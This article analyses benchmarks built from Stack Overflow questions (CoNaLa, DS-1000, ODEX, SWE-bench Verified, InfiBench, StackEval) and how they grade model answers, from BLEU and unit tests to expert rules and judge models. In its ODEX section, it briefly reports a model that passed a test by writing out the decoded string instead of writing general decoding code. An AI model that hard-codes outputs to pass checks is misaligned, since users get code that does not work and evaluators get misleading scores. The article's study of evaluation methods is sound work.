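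The failure likely occurs because voters on Stack Exchange seldom have to choose between a relevant answer and an irrelevant one, or between a human answer and a machine-written one. A grader trained on these votes can learn which of several human answers readers like, but not how to make other comparisons, and the answers in a benchmark for language models are almost all machine-written.

Within a thread, votes track quality to some extent. When people compared the top-voted answer with the worst one without knowing the votes, they preferred the top-voted answer in 79.1% of 134 pairs. But the top-voted answer is often not the best possible one. As early as 2023, people preferred ChatGPT's answer to it in 57% of another 556 pairs.

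### Readers who miss mistakes

Votes can only reflect accuracy if voters notice errors. In one test, Rosset and colleagues had ChatGPT break a good answer into claims, make each claim false but believable, and put the answer back together. People preferred the top-voted human answer to the falsified one only 61.0% of the time.

Kabir and colleagues tested this more directly. They gave 12 programmers, most of them students, up to eight Stack Overflow questions, each with ChatGPT's answer and a human one in random order. The participants could run the code and search the web, but not look up the thread or ask ChatGPT. They each got through about five questions in 20 minutes. They failed to recognize a wrong answer 39% of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong.

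The last figure, 77%, sounds worse than it is because ChatGPT's answers to five of the eight questions were wrong, so someone choosing without regard to accuracy would have picked a wrong one about 63% of the time. It also comes from only about 20 choices. It shows that a reader's preference is weak evidence that an answer is right, but not that errors attract readers. Seven of the 12 participants said they were convinced by ChatGPT's logical explanations and readable, thorough solutions. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, but the researchers found no significant link between how well participants knew a topic and how often they missed the errors.

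## CoNaLa, DS-1000 and ODEX: running the code when several solutions work

Readers miss mistakes, but when an answer is code, a computer can run it and check the result. In principle this also allows for valid alternatives, since two programs with hardly a word in common can produce the same output. But the researchers who turned Stack Overflow questions into coding tests started by comparing text, which was much easier.

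### CoNaLa: code scored like a translation

Yin, Deng and colleagues wanted to collect pairs of an English request and the code that carries it out (*Learning to Mine Aligned Code and Natural Language Pairs from Stack Overflow*, 2018). They drew questions from a March 2017 data dump, favouring those with the most views, and read the three highest-scoring answers to each. Only "how to" questions, such as how to merge two dictionaries, suited the purpose. Of the 418 Python questions they looked at, 152 (36%) were "how to" questions.

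In close to 70% of the Python cases, the code that answered the question was only part of a code block, and the rest loaded a library, set up example data or did something irrelevant. Many questions also had several correct solutions, and Yin and colleagues warn that their annotator may not have labelled them all. They add that it can be hard to tell a wrong solution from one that is odd but correct.

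The same team at Carnegie Mellon University then released CoNaLa, a public challenge with 2,379 training pairs and 500 test pairs. Crowd workers had rewritten each request to include details from the code. For example, "How do I check if all elements in a list are the same?" became "check if all elements in list `mylist` are the same", and the stored solution is `len(set(mylist)) == 1`. Competing systems received the rewritten request and produced code, which the organisers scored with BLEU. According to the FAQ on CoNaLa's website, unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and check the outputs, would have been better, but the code relied on so many libraries that writing the tests was "not feasible given our time and resource constraints".

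BLEU was a poor substitute. For *Out of the BLEU* (2022), experienced developers graded code that five models had written for 472 CoNaLa requests, from 0 to 4. BLEU was arguably the worst of the study's metrics at reproducing the developers' judgement, while ROUGE-L and ChrF, which compares short runs of characters, did best. *MATCH* (2025) later found correlations of 0.15 to 0.29 between BLEU scores and the same grades, depending on the formula.

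### Nine answers, all scored zero

Answers that mix code with prose can score even lower. In *SoTaNa*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave nine language models 420 Stack Overflow questions. One was the question about file extensions in PHP, whose reference answer was only the function name pathinfo(). Five models recommended that function. Two gave a valid alternative, splitting the name at the dot with explode(). One model repeated the question, and one told the reader to answer the question on Stack Overflow. All nine answers scored 0 on BLEU, ROUGE-L and CIDEr, an overlap metric from image captioning.

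Formatting probably explains why even the pathinfo() answers got no credit. The stored reference has HTML tags attached directly to the function's name, so software that splits text at spaces would treat the tags and name as one word, which wouldn't match the name alone. Removing the tags might have earned those five answers some credit, but it would not have helped the two that used explode().

Volunteers with at least three years of software development experience rated the accuracy of the models' answers to 50 of the questions, with 3 as the top score. The smallest LLaMA model had the lowest average of the nine models, 0.02, but the highest score on METEOR, a fourth overlap metric. The model rated most accurate, at 2.16, came second on METEOR.

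### DS-1000: making a forum question runnable

*DS-1000* (Lai, Li and colleagues, 2022) grades answers by running them, which CoNaLa's organisers lacked the resources to do. The benchmark has 1,000 problems about seven Python libraries for data science, such as NumPy and Pandas. Five members of the team spent about 1,200 hours building it.

DS-1000 sampled 4,500 questions that had an accepted answer, at least one vote and at least 1,000 views. Annotators scored each question on whether it included example input and output, was clear and useful, would be hard for a model, and had a solution that someone could check. Only 451 questions remained. More than half of the 4,500 were removed because the asker wanted an explanation, not code.

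A Stack Overflow question rarely contains everything a computer needs to run the answer. For each question, the annotators wrote code that loads the libraries and creates the data, and they specified which variable must hold the answer, for example `result`. The model writes the rest. The annotators also chose a fixed version of each library, since a line that works in one version of TensorFlow can fail in an older one.

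A test then runs the finished program and compares its output with the expected output. An exact comparison would reject many correct programs, so the annotators adapted the tests to each problem. Some tests allow for small rounding differences, and others use statistics to check random output, such as 100 samples from a distribution. When a question left something open, such as the colours of a chart, the annotators decided for themselves what to accept. Each problem has 1.6 tests on average.

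Someone who asks for a faster way to process a large table doesn't want a loop that goes through it row by row, even if the loop gives the right numbers. About a fifth of the problems in DS-1000 (19.4%) therefore have what Lai and colleagues call surface-form constraints, which require or forbid a particular function or keyword in the code. These constraints also check the text of the code, but only for one detail that matters. They can still reject a good answer, because a ban on the word "for" would also fail a program that uses a short, harmless loop.

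To measure the tests' reliability, the team ran them on 2,800 programs by Codex-002, an OpenAI model, with 40 programs for each of 70 problems, and reviewed the programs by hand. Of the programs that passed, 1.8% were wrong, and of those that failed, 0.5% were right. If programs pass about 43% of the time, as this model's did on the whole benchmark, the tests reject fewer than one in a hundred correct programs.

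The figures look a little worse when counted by problem. At least one wrong program passed in four of the 70 problems (5.7%), and at least one correct program failed in four. By comparison, an earlier study with a different model found wrong programs passing in 60% of problems on APPS, a benchmark of competition puzzles. The main weakness of this check is its age, since Codex-002 dates from 2022 and a stronger model may solve problems in ways that the annotators never saw when they wrote and corrected the tests.

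### ODEX: tests for CoNaLa's own questions

In *Execution-Based Evaluation for Open-Domain Code Generation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) later added 1,707 human-written tests to pairs from CoNaLa and its multilingual sequel, MCoNaLa. The resulting benchmark, ODEX, has 945 problems, with 439 requests in English, 252 in Russian, 164 in Japanese and 90 in Spanish. It covers 79 libraries, compared with seven in DS-1000, though nearly half of its problems need no library.

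Four undergraduates, chosen from 20 applicants, prepared the problems. They turned each snippet into a function with named inputs, added the libraries it needed, wrote the tests and checked that the original solution passed. Some requests needed workarounds. A program that contacts a website may get a different reply each time, so the test supplies a fake reply. If the task is to pick random whole numbers from 3 to 5, the test checks only that the results fall in that range.

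ODEX shows that comparing a program's text with a reference solution can give misleading scores. One correct solution that differed from the reference scored 4.8 out of 100 on BLEU, while a wrong one that called `match` where it needed `findall` scored 92.5. Another wrong program scored 100 because its only error was a missing space inside a string, and BLEU ignores spaces. Across the dataset, programs that passed the tests and programs that failed had almost the same spread of BLEU scores.

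However, many ODEX problems have only one or two tests. Wang and colleagues argue that one test is enough for most requests, because the best model's pass rate hardly changed when they used one test instead of all, but with so few tests it had little room to change. On the 112 English problems with at least three tests, the pass rate was 60.7% with one random test and 52.7% with all of them, so about one in eight programs that passed the single test failed another. One model, asked for code to decode a particular string, wrote out the decoded text and passed, though the asker presumably wanted code that would work on other strings.

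### One question with two working solutions

CoNaLa's stored solution to the request about `mylist` is `len(set(mylist)) == 1`, which removes duplicates from the list and checks that one item is left. Another solution, `all(x == mylist[0] for x in mylist)`, compares every item with the first.

To run either solution, a tester has to put it in a function and settle three things that the asker never mentioned:

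- The function's name and arguments. The test has to call something, so the request must say, for instance, that the function is `all_same` and takes one list.
- The form of the output. A program that prints "yes" would satisfy a person at a keyboard, but a test that expects the value `True` would fail it.
- The inputs. The two solutions agree on ordinary lists but not on every list.

| Input | `len(set(mylist)) == 1` | `all(x == mylist[0] for x in mylist)` |
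|---|---|---|
| `[5, 5, 5]` | True | True |
| `[5, 5, 6]` | False | False |
| `[]` (an empty list) | False | True |
| `[[1], [1]]` (a list of lists) | Error | True |

In *Are all items in list the same?*, a thread on a Python mailing list, MRAB (2019) points out that `all` returns True for an empty list. The asker had given up on `set` because it fails when the items are themselves lists. One participant in *Improving the all_equal recipe in itertools doc* calls a third solution, `mylist.count(mylist[0]) == len(mylist)`, a favourite, but it raises an error on an empty list.

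The request doesn't say whether the items of an empty list are all the same, so none of these programs is wrong. But a tester who gets the expected outputs by running the stored solution will record False for the empty list, and the second solution will fail. ODEX's check that every stored solution passes its own tests wouldn't reveal this. The tester can leave out the last two rows, which lets all three programs pass, or add a sentence to the request saying what should happen in those cases, which makes it more precise than the original question.

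### Questions that tests leave out or change

Running an answer can score it only when the answer is code. That ruled out almost two-thirds of the Python questions that Yin and colleagues examined and more than half of those that Lai and colleagues started with. It would rule out nearly everything on Explain Like I'm Five. Even for a coding question, a test checks only the code, so the score doesn't reflect whether the explanation is clear or whether the model warned the user that a command it suggested would erase work.

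The remaining questions also differ somewhat from what people asked, partly to keep models from succeeding by memorization. Lai and colleagues found that Codex-002 solved 72.5% of 20 selected problems from a popular NumPy exercise set, but only 23.6% after they changed the meaning slightly, such as by asking for the smallest value instead of the largest. In 36% of cases it still gave the answer to the original problem. The team therefore altered many of its own problems, and 549 of the 1,000 in DS-1000 are variations that nobody posted on Stack Overflow.

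Extra detail can make a question much easier. When Wang and colleagues showed the best model one of the tests along with each English request, its pass rate on ODEX rose from 47% to 63%. Some of the earlier failures probably came from misunderstanding what the function should take in or return, which a person could have cleared up with one follow-up question. Benchmark builders disagree about how much detail to add. *DSCodeBench* (2025), a rival benchmark, criticises DS-1000 for vague wording and for leaving in conversational text from the forum. But real users write that way, so a benchmark that tidies up every question no longer measures whether a model can work out what they mean.

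### SWE-bench Verified: tests that reject correct solutions

Writing tests by hand is slow, and one alternative is to use existing tests. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes bug reports and feature requests from the GitHub pages of 12 Python projects. The projects' developers had already resolved each one with a code change that came with tests. A model gets the report and the old code, and must change the code so that the tests pass without seeing them. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems, with three engineers per problem, and kept 500 that seemed fair. This set, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard measure of coding ability.

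The review missed a lot. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them:

| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
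| Tests demand details of one particular implementation | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one problem, a user of Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, asked for its diagrams to show type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data it handles. The developers' solution included a new function called get_annotation, and their tests import it by name. The user's request doesn't include that name, so a model that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before the tests start. In another problem, the developers had fixed three bugs at once, but the description covers only one. Models often fixed that bug and failed the tests for the other two.

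The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model struggled with, where faulty tests are most likely to turn up. That is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark if the 362 problems outside that group were all sound. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by a research group that runs the benchmark itself, gives an earlier estimate of 5% to 10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI has an interest in blaming the tests for its models' failures, but anyone can check the two examples above.

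Contamination makes faulty tests more damaging, since a model that saw the developers' solution during training may know the name that the tests require, while a model that solves the problem independently can fail. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. One of them requires a parameter called edit_only, which the description doesn't specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django, the project involved, had added the parameter around version 4.1.

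OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but later withdrew that advice. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review led by AI agents flagged 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and human engineers flagged 249. Some tasks had overly strict tests, and others had tests so loose that incomplete solutions passed. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By these counts, only 66% to 73% of the tasks were sound, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some broken ones.

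OpenAI says the tests are strict because developers write tests to check one specific change, not to judge every possible solution. The DS-1000 annotators wrote tests to judge programs they had not yet seen, then read samples of those programs and corrected the tests. That may be why the tests rejected so few correct answers.

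## InfiBench: criteria written by experts for each question

Tests can grade only code, and many programming questions need something else, such as the name of a setting or the cause of an error message. *InfiBench* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2024) includes such questions. It has 234 questions from Stack Overflow, covering 15 programming languages, and an expert wrote marking rules for each one. Ordinary software applies the rules, with no judge model, so scoring takes little compute and the same answer always gets the same score. The fairness of the score depends on how well the expert anticipated the answers.

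### From 23.54 million questions to 234

| Selection step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Everything on Stack Overflow up to 14 June 2023 | 23.54 million |
| An accepted answer and at least three upvoted answers | 1,090,238 |
| Enough views for the question's age | 17,402 |
| A programming language that the team wanted to cover | 13,854 |
| Experts chose the question and wrote rules for it | 270 |
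| The question survived trial runs on models | 234 |

Li and colleagues required each question to have three upvoted answers so that the experts would have good answers to work from. This requirement also favours questions with several solutions, which are the hardest to mark by fixed rules.

In the third step, the team plotted the logarithm of each question's view count against its age and kept those above a sloping line. If they used natural logarithms, a question 1,000 days old needed about 4,900 views and one 3,000 days old needed more than five million. That threshold removes most of the oldest threads, whose answers have had the most time to go out of date.

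The mix of languages doesn't match Stack Overflow's. JavaScript made up 35% of the 13,854 questions but only 19% of the final set, because the team based its quotas on a survey of developers at its own company, ByteDance, and wanted about ten questions even in less common languages. Five ByteDance experts, each responsible for one area such as web pages or data science, then picked questions from a random pool about twice as large as needed.

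After experts had written rules for 270 questions, the team ran more than 30 models on them and removed questions whose rules turned out to be incorrect or "out of distribution". So few questions were left in Kotlin, Swift and VBA that the team dropped those languages, which account for 29 of the 36 questions removed in total. Trial runs can catch rules that reject good answers but, as with DS-1000's tests, only for the kinds of solution that those models gave.

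### Why the experts rewrote the questions

The experts also turned each post into a short, explicit instruction, partly to match how people write to chatbots. Li and colleagues looked at conversations from ShareGPT, a site where people post their chats with ChatGPT, and found that users tend to type brief commands like "Fix problem", whereas Stack Overflow posts are longer and more polite.

The other reason for rewording was contamination. A model is less likely to recognize a reworded thread from its training data, though it could still recognize the underlying problem.

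For some questions, the expert had to add details that the graders needed, such as the name of a function or a sentence with gaps to fill. These additions mattered a great deal when the team scored Stack Overflow's own answers.

### Four ways to award a point

Each question is worth one point, which the expert can divide. If an answer should contain four keywords with weights of 2, 1, 1 and 1, they earn 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 points. A model's score is its total divided by 234. The expert chose from four graders:

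| Grader | Share of questions | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 57.41% | Whether the answer contains certain words or patterns |
| Unit tests | 19.26% | Whether the code gives the right output |
| Blank filling | 12.22% | What the model puts in the gaps of a set text |
| ROUGE | 11.85% | How many words the answer shares with a shortened human answer |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some questions use two graders. They also seem to describe the benchmark's first release, the InfiCoder Team's *InfiCoder-Eval*, which had 270 questions. The shares correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 270 (155, 52, 33 and 32), but not out of 234.

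Some keyword rules are simple lists. An answer to one JavaScript question earns a third of a point for each of "less secure app", "app password" and "factor authentication". The first phrase relates to one way of letting a program sign in to a Google account, and the other two relate to another. An answer that fully explains one method therefore loses marks for not mentioning the other, even though the user needs only one. Wrong answers can also earn marks. The keywords for one PHP question are "redirect", "route" and "login", and a wrong answer could easily contain all three.

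Fill-in-the-blank questions make answers more predictable by giving the model a text to complete. One question about buttons in Dart, a language for mobile apps, has five gaps worth 0.2 points each. GPT-4 filled them all correctly but then added more text, which caused errors in the software that extracts the answers, and it scored 0.2 instead of 1. Li and colleagues say that this grader also measures how well a model follows instructions, and the 0.8 points GPT-4 lost here reflect only that.

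The unit tests work much as they do in DS-1000. In one example, the model has to write a function, processURL, that turns a Google Drive link into a download address. The test compares the result with one exact address, so a function that returned a different working address would fail.

ROUGE is for questions whose answers are mostly prose. The expert shortens an answer from the thread and sets the range of ROUGE scores that counts. In one case, a score of 0.30 or less earns nothing and 0.51 or more earns the full point. In between,

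points = (ROUGE − 0.30) / (0.51 − 0.30)

so a score of 0.40 earns 0.48 points. The prompt for these questions tells the model to answer as briefly as possible. That reduces the trouble ROUGE has with long answers, though not its trouble with valid alternatives.

A model gets ten tries at each question, and only the best one counts. This raises scores a lot. GPT-4 averaged 56.94% per try but scored 70.64% with ten tries and 79.75% with 100.

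### A Tailwind CSS answer that scored nothing

Tailwind CSS is a tool for styling web pages. Instead of writing a separate style sheet, a developer adds short class names to the page itself, such as `p-4` for padding. In one InfiBench question, someone wants to style the direct children of a "section" box, meaning the elements immediately inside it. They know how to select these elements in ordinary CSS, the standard styling language, with `div.section > div`, and want the Tailwind equivalent.

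The top answer, with 289 votes, uses a Tailwind 3.1 feature to put `[&>*]:p-4` on the box, where `&` stands for the box and `>*` for all its direct children. The next answer, with 104 votes, adds a shortcut containing `& > *` to Tailwind's settings file. Since both answers contain an `&` followed by a `>`, the expert made that pattern the only criterion, and an answer without it gets no points.

GPT-4 replied that Tailwind had no direct way to do this, and suggested a CSS rule that selects `div.section > div` and applies Tailwind's styles with the `@apply` command. The rule contains `>` but not `&`, so the answer scored 0. The method works, and GeeksforGeeks' *How to Access All Direct Children of a Div in Tailwind CSS* recommends a very similar rule. But GPT-4 was wrong to say that there was no direct way, and the asker already knew the CSS selector, so a human marker might have given partial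 credit, which the criterion doesn't allow.

In December 2023, Tailwind 3.4 added an even simpler method, `*:p-4` (Tailwind CSS, 2023). *Apply a style to a children with Tailwind*, a developer's guide, recommends this form for Tailwind 4 and notes that the older one still works.

| Answer | Styles the direct children? | Contains `&` then `>`? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[&>*]:p-4` | Yes | Yes | 1 |
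| A shortcut defined with `& > *` | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| A CSS rule for `div.section > div` with `@apply` | Yes, through a style sheet | No | 0 |
| `*:p-4` | Yes, from version 3.4 | No | 0 |

The last row is the most worrying because the answer is clearly valid and arguably the best of the four. The expert could not have allowed for it, since the feature came out six months after the team collected its questions. Unless somebody updates the rule, a model will lose the point for an answer that is correct in the current version of Tailwind.

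### The check against people

To see whether the rules match human judgement, Li and colleagues drew 100 questions at random and collected answers from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Codestral, a coding model from Mistral. For each question they picked two of the three answers, and an expert decided whether one was more correct, both were correct or both were wrong.

The team converted InfiBench's scores into the same four verdicts. If two answers' scores differed by more than 0.2 points, the higher-scoring answer counted as better. Otherwise, both counted as correct if the higher score was above 0.5, and as wrong if not. GPT-4o also judged each pair twice, once with the answers in each order, and its preference counted only if it was the same both times.

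When the expert and the automatic grader each rated one answer in a pair above the other, InfiBench agreed with the expert in 40 of 47 pairs (85.1%), and GPT-4o agreed with the expert in 35 of 45 (77.8%). Li and colleagues conclude that their method is closer to human judgement, but they claim only "more than 80% confidence" in the difference, which amounts to a few pairs.

These rates leave out more than half of the pairs. The full results are less flattering to both graders:

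| Expert's verdict | Pairs | Same verdict from InfiBench | Same verdict from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer better | 31 | 23 | 23 |
| Second answer better | 23 | 17 | 12 |
| Both correct | 34 | 10 | 15 |
| Both wrong | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| All pairs | 100 | 56 | 50 |

Over all 100 pairs, Cohen's kappa is 0.41 for InfiBench and 0.29 for GPT-4o. InfiBench still agrees more with the experts, but neither agrees closely.

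The two graders make different mistakes. GPT-4o never judged both answers wrong when the expert did. Li and colleagues say that long, confident answers with invented details misled GPT-4o, while InfiBench checked for the key concepts a useful answer must contain. The bottom rows fit this explanation, but they don't report how many errors came from such answers. A judge model that also had a reference answer might have been harder to mislead.

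InfiBench is too strict. In 24 of the 34 pairs where the expert judged both answers correct, at least one lost more than a fifth of its point. Li and colleagues acknowledge that pattern matching can cause this. This result is the best direct evidence that the rules reject valid alternatives, and the 85.1% figure does not include it.

The experts who judged the pairs had also written the rules. They didn't know which model had written an answer or how the automatic graders had scored it, but they already had firm ideas about what each answer should contain. The test therefore shows how well the rules capture the experts' opinions, not whether other programmers would agree. Li and colleagues accept that the scores are subjective. They had the experts read and discuss each other's rules, which should have removed some personal quirks.

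### How Stack Overflow's own answers score

Li and colleagues also used the graders to score human answers from the original threads. The accepted answers scored 52.90%, the top-voted answers 56.28%, and the best of the ten top-voted answers in each thread 65.18%. GPT-4, with its ten tries, scored 70.64%.

The team sees this as good news about contamination. If copying the thread earns only 65.18%, a model can't get a top score just by memorizing Stack Overflow. They add that models trained on Stack Overflow data had no significant advantage over the others. But the breakdown by grader suggests a different explanation for the low human scores:

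| Answers | Overall | Keywords | Unit tests | Blanks | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 52.90% | 67.58% | 6.00% | 21.73% | 79.94% |
| Top-voted | 56.28% | 73.01% | 6.00% | 16.92% | 79.94% |
| Best of ten top-voted | 65.18% | 83.27% | 7.00% | 30.38% | 79.94% |
| GPT-4, best of ten tries | 70.64% | 66.61% | 76.00% | 58.08% | 84.27% |

(The ROUGE figure is the same for all three sets of human answers, which the team doesn't explain.)

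The human answers score very badly on unit tests and blanks, and these two graders account for roughly two-thirds of the marks that the best of ten lose. The people who wrote the answers had never seen the rewritten questions, so they couldn't have known that their code had to define a function called processURL, or that their advice had to fit a sentence with five gaps. GPT-4 was given the rewritten questions, and its lead over the best human answers comes almost entirely from the ones scored by these two graders. It scored lower than the accepted answers on keywords.

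So the 65.18% is a poor guide to how much memorization could help. A model that had memorized a thread could put the code into a function with the right name, or move the key terms into the gaps, without copying the answer word for word. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that finding the right thread and making moderate changes should be enough to solve the questions. They also trained a version of Code Llama, Meta's coding model, on Stack Overflow data with the benchmark's questions filtered out, and its score rose from 46.37% to 60.74%. That gain came from general knowledge and practice, not memorized answers, but it shows that knowledge from the site still helps with the rewritten questions.

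The format problem doesn't explain the keyword scores. Experts used highly voted answers as a guide when they wrote the rules, yet accepted answers lost about a third of the keyword marks. Some of these may have been incomplete or out of date. Others probably solved the asker's problem in a way the rule didn't cover, or without mentioning an alternative the rule required. Nobody has read the low-scoring human answers to see how often each happened, so we can't say how much of the loss is unfair.

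GPT-4 earned no marks on 24 questions, even with 100 tries at each. On the same questions, the best of ten human answers averaged 64.58%, about the same as on the whole benchmark. Most of the criteria for these questions can therefore be met, at least by someone who knows the solution in the thread.

The model rankings are now mainly of historical interest. Li and colleagues tested more than 100 models, but the leaderboard on their project page has no models newer than mid-2024, and GPT-4 is in first place. A current model could do much better or could lose marks for newer solutions like Tailwind's, and the overall score wouldn't show which had happened.

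Fixing the rules would take more of the experts' time, which already kept the benchmark small. Even after the quotas, it has only ten questions each for Rust and Ruby. Kim, Garg and colleagues criticize InfiBench in *CodeAssistBench (CAB)* for needing so much manual work and for asking every question in a single turn, so a model can't ask for a missing detail.

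## StackEval: a judge model compares answers with the accepted one

StackEval replaces expert-written rules with a judge model. The judge reads a question, a model's answer and the accepted answer from the original thread, then decides whether the model's answer would have solved the asker's problem. Nobody has to predict which words a good answer will contain, so the benchmark can hold four times as many questions as InfiBench. But the judge makes mistakes, and other readers often prefer a different answer to the accepted one.

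*StackEval* (Shah, Genc and Araci, 2024) describes the benchmark and a test of several judge models against human experts. All three researchers work for Prosus, a technology investor that owns Stack Overflow. Stack Overflow's *Who watches the watchers?* presents the work as evidence that the forum's answers make good reference data, and mentions that the company licenses those answers commercially. Prosus therefore has an interest in the result, though the researchers published their data and code.

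### 925 questions and a four-point scale

The team started with public data dumps from Stack Overflow and related sites such as Ask Ubuntu. To stay in, a question needed an accepted answer, and both had to have one upvote or more. They dropped any question-and-answer pair that contained an image or a link, or that exceeded 16,000 characters. From the rest, they sampled questions based on each programming language's popularity in a 2023 developer survey, then reviewed them by hand for clarity, relevance and accuracy.

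The final set has 925 questions from January 2018 to September 2023, covering 25 languages. Some ask for code or a bug fix. Others ask how something works, a type of question DS-1000 had to leave out. The vote filter is much looser than InfiBench's, since a single upvote may reflect one reader's opinion. The ban on links probably removed many answers that cited official documentation.

The judge scores each answer from 0 to 3:

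| Score | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Optimal | Accurate and detailed, with guidance that helps the user apply it |
| 2 | Acceptable | Accurate and covers the main points, so the user can proceed without more help |
| 1 | Partially unacceptable | Partly correct, but with errors or gaps that send the user back to searching |
| 0 | Fully unacceptable | Wrong, irrelevant or seriously misleading |

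A score of 2 or 3 counts as acceptable, and a model's result is its acceptance rate, the share of its answers that score at least 2. Under the judge's instructions, extra tips and background count only toward a 3, so a long answer gains nothing over a short one that already solves the problem. Length could still affect the judge's choice between 1 and 2, where it has to decide whether a missing detail matters.

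### The test on 136 questions

To check the judges, the team took 136 of the questions and collected one answer to each from GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Code Llama or Mistral Medium. Two experts compared each answer with the accepted one and labelled it, and a third reviewed the labels and made the final decision. Prosus staff helped with the labelling. Toqan's *LLM as a Judge* (2024), a page on Prosus's leaderboard site, describes the 136 questions as a mix of technical and non-technical, which conflicts with the paper's account that all of them came from StackEval.

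Each judge then graded the same answers under four conditions. It saw the question and answer alone, or it also had to reason step by step before scoring, or it also saw the accepted answer, or both. The figures are agreement rates with the experts on whether an answer was acceptable, averaged over ten runs:

| Judge | No help | Reasoning | Reference answer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78.3% | 73.9% | 83.6% | 84.4% |
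| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.3% | 81.7% | 82.1% | 82.8% |
| WizardLM-2 8x22B | 80.7% | 77.6% | 81.9% | 81.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.7% | 76.1% | 80.3% | 81.2% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 79.9% | 80.1% | 81.1% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71.3% | 66.6% | 72.9% | 74.9% |

Reasoning without a reference answer made four of the six judges worse. The reference answer helped all six. GPT-4 Turbo gained a net of about seven verdicts out of 136, while the other five judges gained one or two each (0.8 to 1.6 points).

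The paper's margins of error, such as ±1.8 points for GPT-4 Turbo's 84.4%, cover only the variation between repeated runs on the same answers. A different set of 136 questions could give a different result. Allowing for that, GPT-4 Turbo's true agreement rate could be from about 78% to 90%, a range that includes the results of most of its rivals. OpenAI's o1-preview had the best acceptance rate on StackEval, but as a judge it agreed with the experts less often than GPT-4 Turbo did, at 80.9%.

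Shah and colleagues also tested whether judges favour their own answers, as Xian and colleagues' three judges did on more general questions. They compared the scores each of the six models gave its own answers with the average scores the other five gave those answers. Without a reference, Llama and Mistral Large scored themselves higher, and the differences were only just significant (p = 0.048 and p = 0.039). With a reference and reasoning, no model scored itself significantly higher. The team suggests that the reference may remove the bias, but the test may also have been too weak to detect it. The comparison also mixes self-preference with general strictness, because a judge that scores all answers strictly could favour its own and still score them no higher than the other models do.

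### What 84.4% means

The most important missing number is the share of the 136 answers that the experts accepted. If they accepted 80%, a judge that called every answer acceptable would agree with them 80% of the time without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, but its value depends on the missing share. If GPT-4 Turbo accepted the same share of answers as the experts, its 84.4% would give these results:

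| Share accepted | Agreement by chance | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| 70% | 58% | 0.63 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.51 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.13 |

The bottom row is unlikely, because the experts probably accepted well under 90% of the 136 answers. Two of the four models that supplied those answers were GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had acceptance rates of 88.0% and 54.4% on the full benchmark. An expert acceptance rate well under 90% would make the agreement moderate to good, but the paper doesn't report enough to calculate it.

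StackEval also doesn't report whether the judge rejected good answers or accepted bad ones in the roughly 21 cases where it disagreed with the experts. This matters because two judges with the same agreement rate can give the same model very different scores. *Judging the Judges* (2024) found that some judges with high agreement rates produced widely divergent scores.

### Correcting a score for the judge's mistakes

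Two numbers describe a judge's mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of truly acceptable answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of unacceptable answers that it rejects. If a model's true acceptance rate is θ, the judge will on average report

observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

The first part is the good answers it accepts and the second is the bad answers it lets through. Solving for θ gives the correction:

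θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models. The formula requires a judge that does better than chance, so that the denominator is above zero.

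Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. These values are assumptions, but they are compatible with StackEval, because such a judge would agree with the experts 84.4% of the time if the experts had accepted 72% of the answers. If this judge accepts 80% of the answers, the corrected rate is (0.8 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.5/0.6, or about 83%.

A correction of three points may seem minor, but its size and direction depend on how good the model is:

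| True acceptance rate | Rate this judge reports |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 83% | 80% |
| 95% | 87% |

The judge scores models too high when their true score is below 75%, because they give many bad answers that it can wrongly accept, and too low when their true score is above 75%. This shrinks the gaps between models, so a true gap of 10 points shows up as six.

This judge could never report more than 90%, even for a perfect model. If GPT-4 Turbo was the judge that gave o1-preview 95.5% on StackEval, it must have accepted at least 95.5% of o1-preview's good answers, so its sensitivity was higher than 0.9 for at least some models. If it accepted good answers at the same rate among the 136 test answers, most of its mistakes there were bad answers that it accepted. Its specificity would then have been about 0.56 if the experts accepted 72% of the answers, or 0.73 if they accepted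 half. Publishing the judge's sensitivity and specificity would settle this.

The correction also adds uncertainty, because sensitivity and specificity are estimated from a limited number of human labels. With 136 labels, 72% of them positive, and the assumed judge, Lee and colleagues' method gives a range of roughly 73% to 94% around the corrected 83%. In another of their examples, with the same judge and an observed rate of 30%, they needed about 200 human labels to get the range below 10 points. They recommend labelling a small pilot sample first, to see whether labelling more good answers or more bad ones would narrow the range faster.

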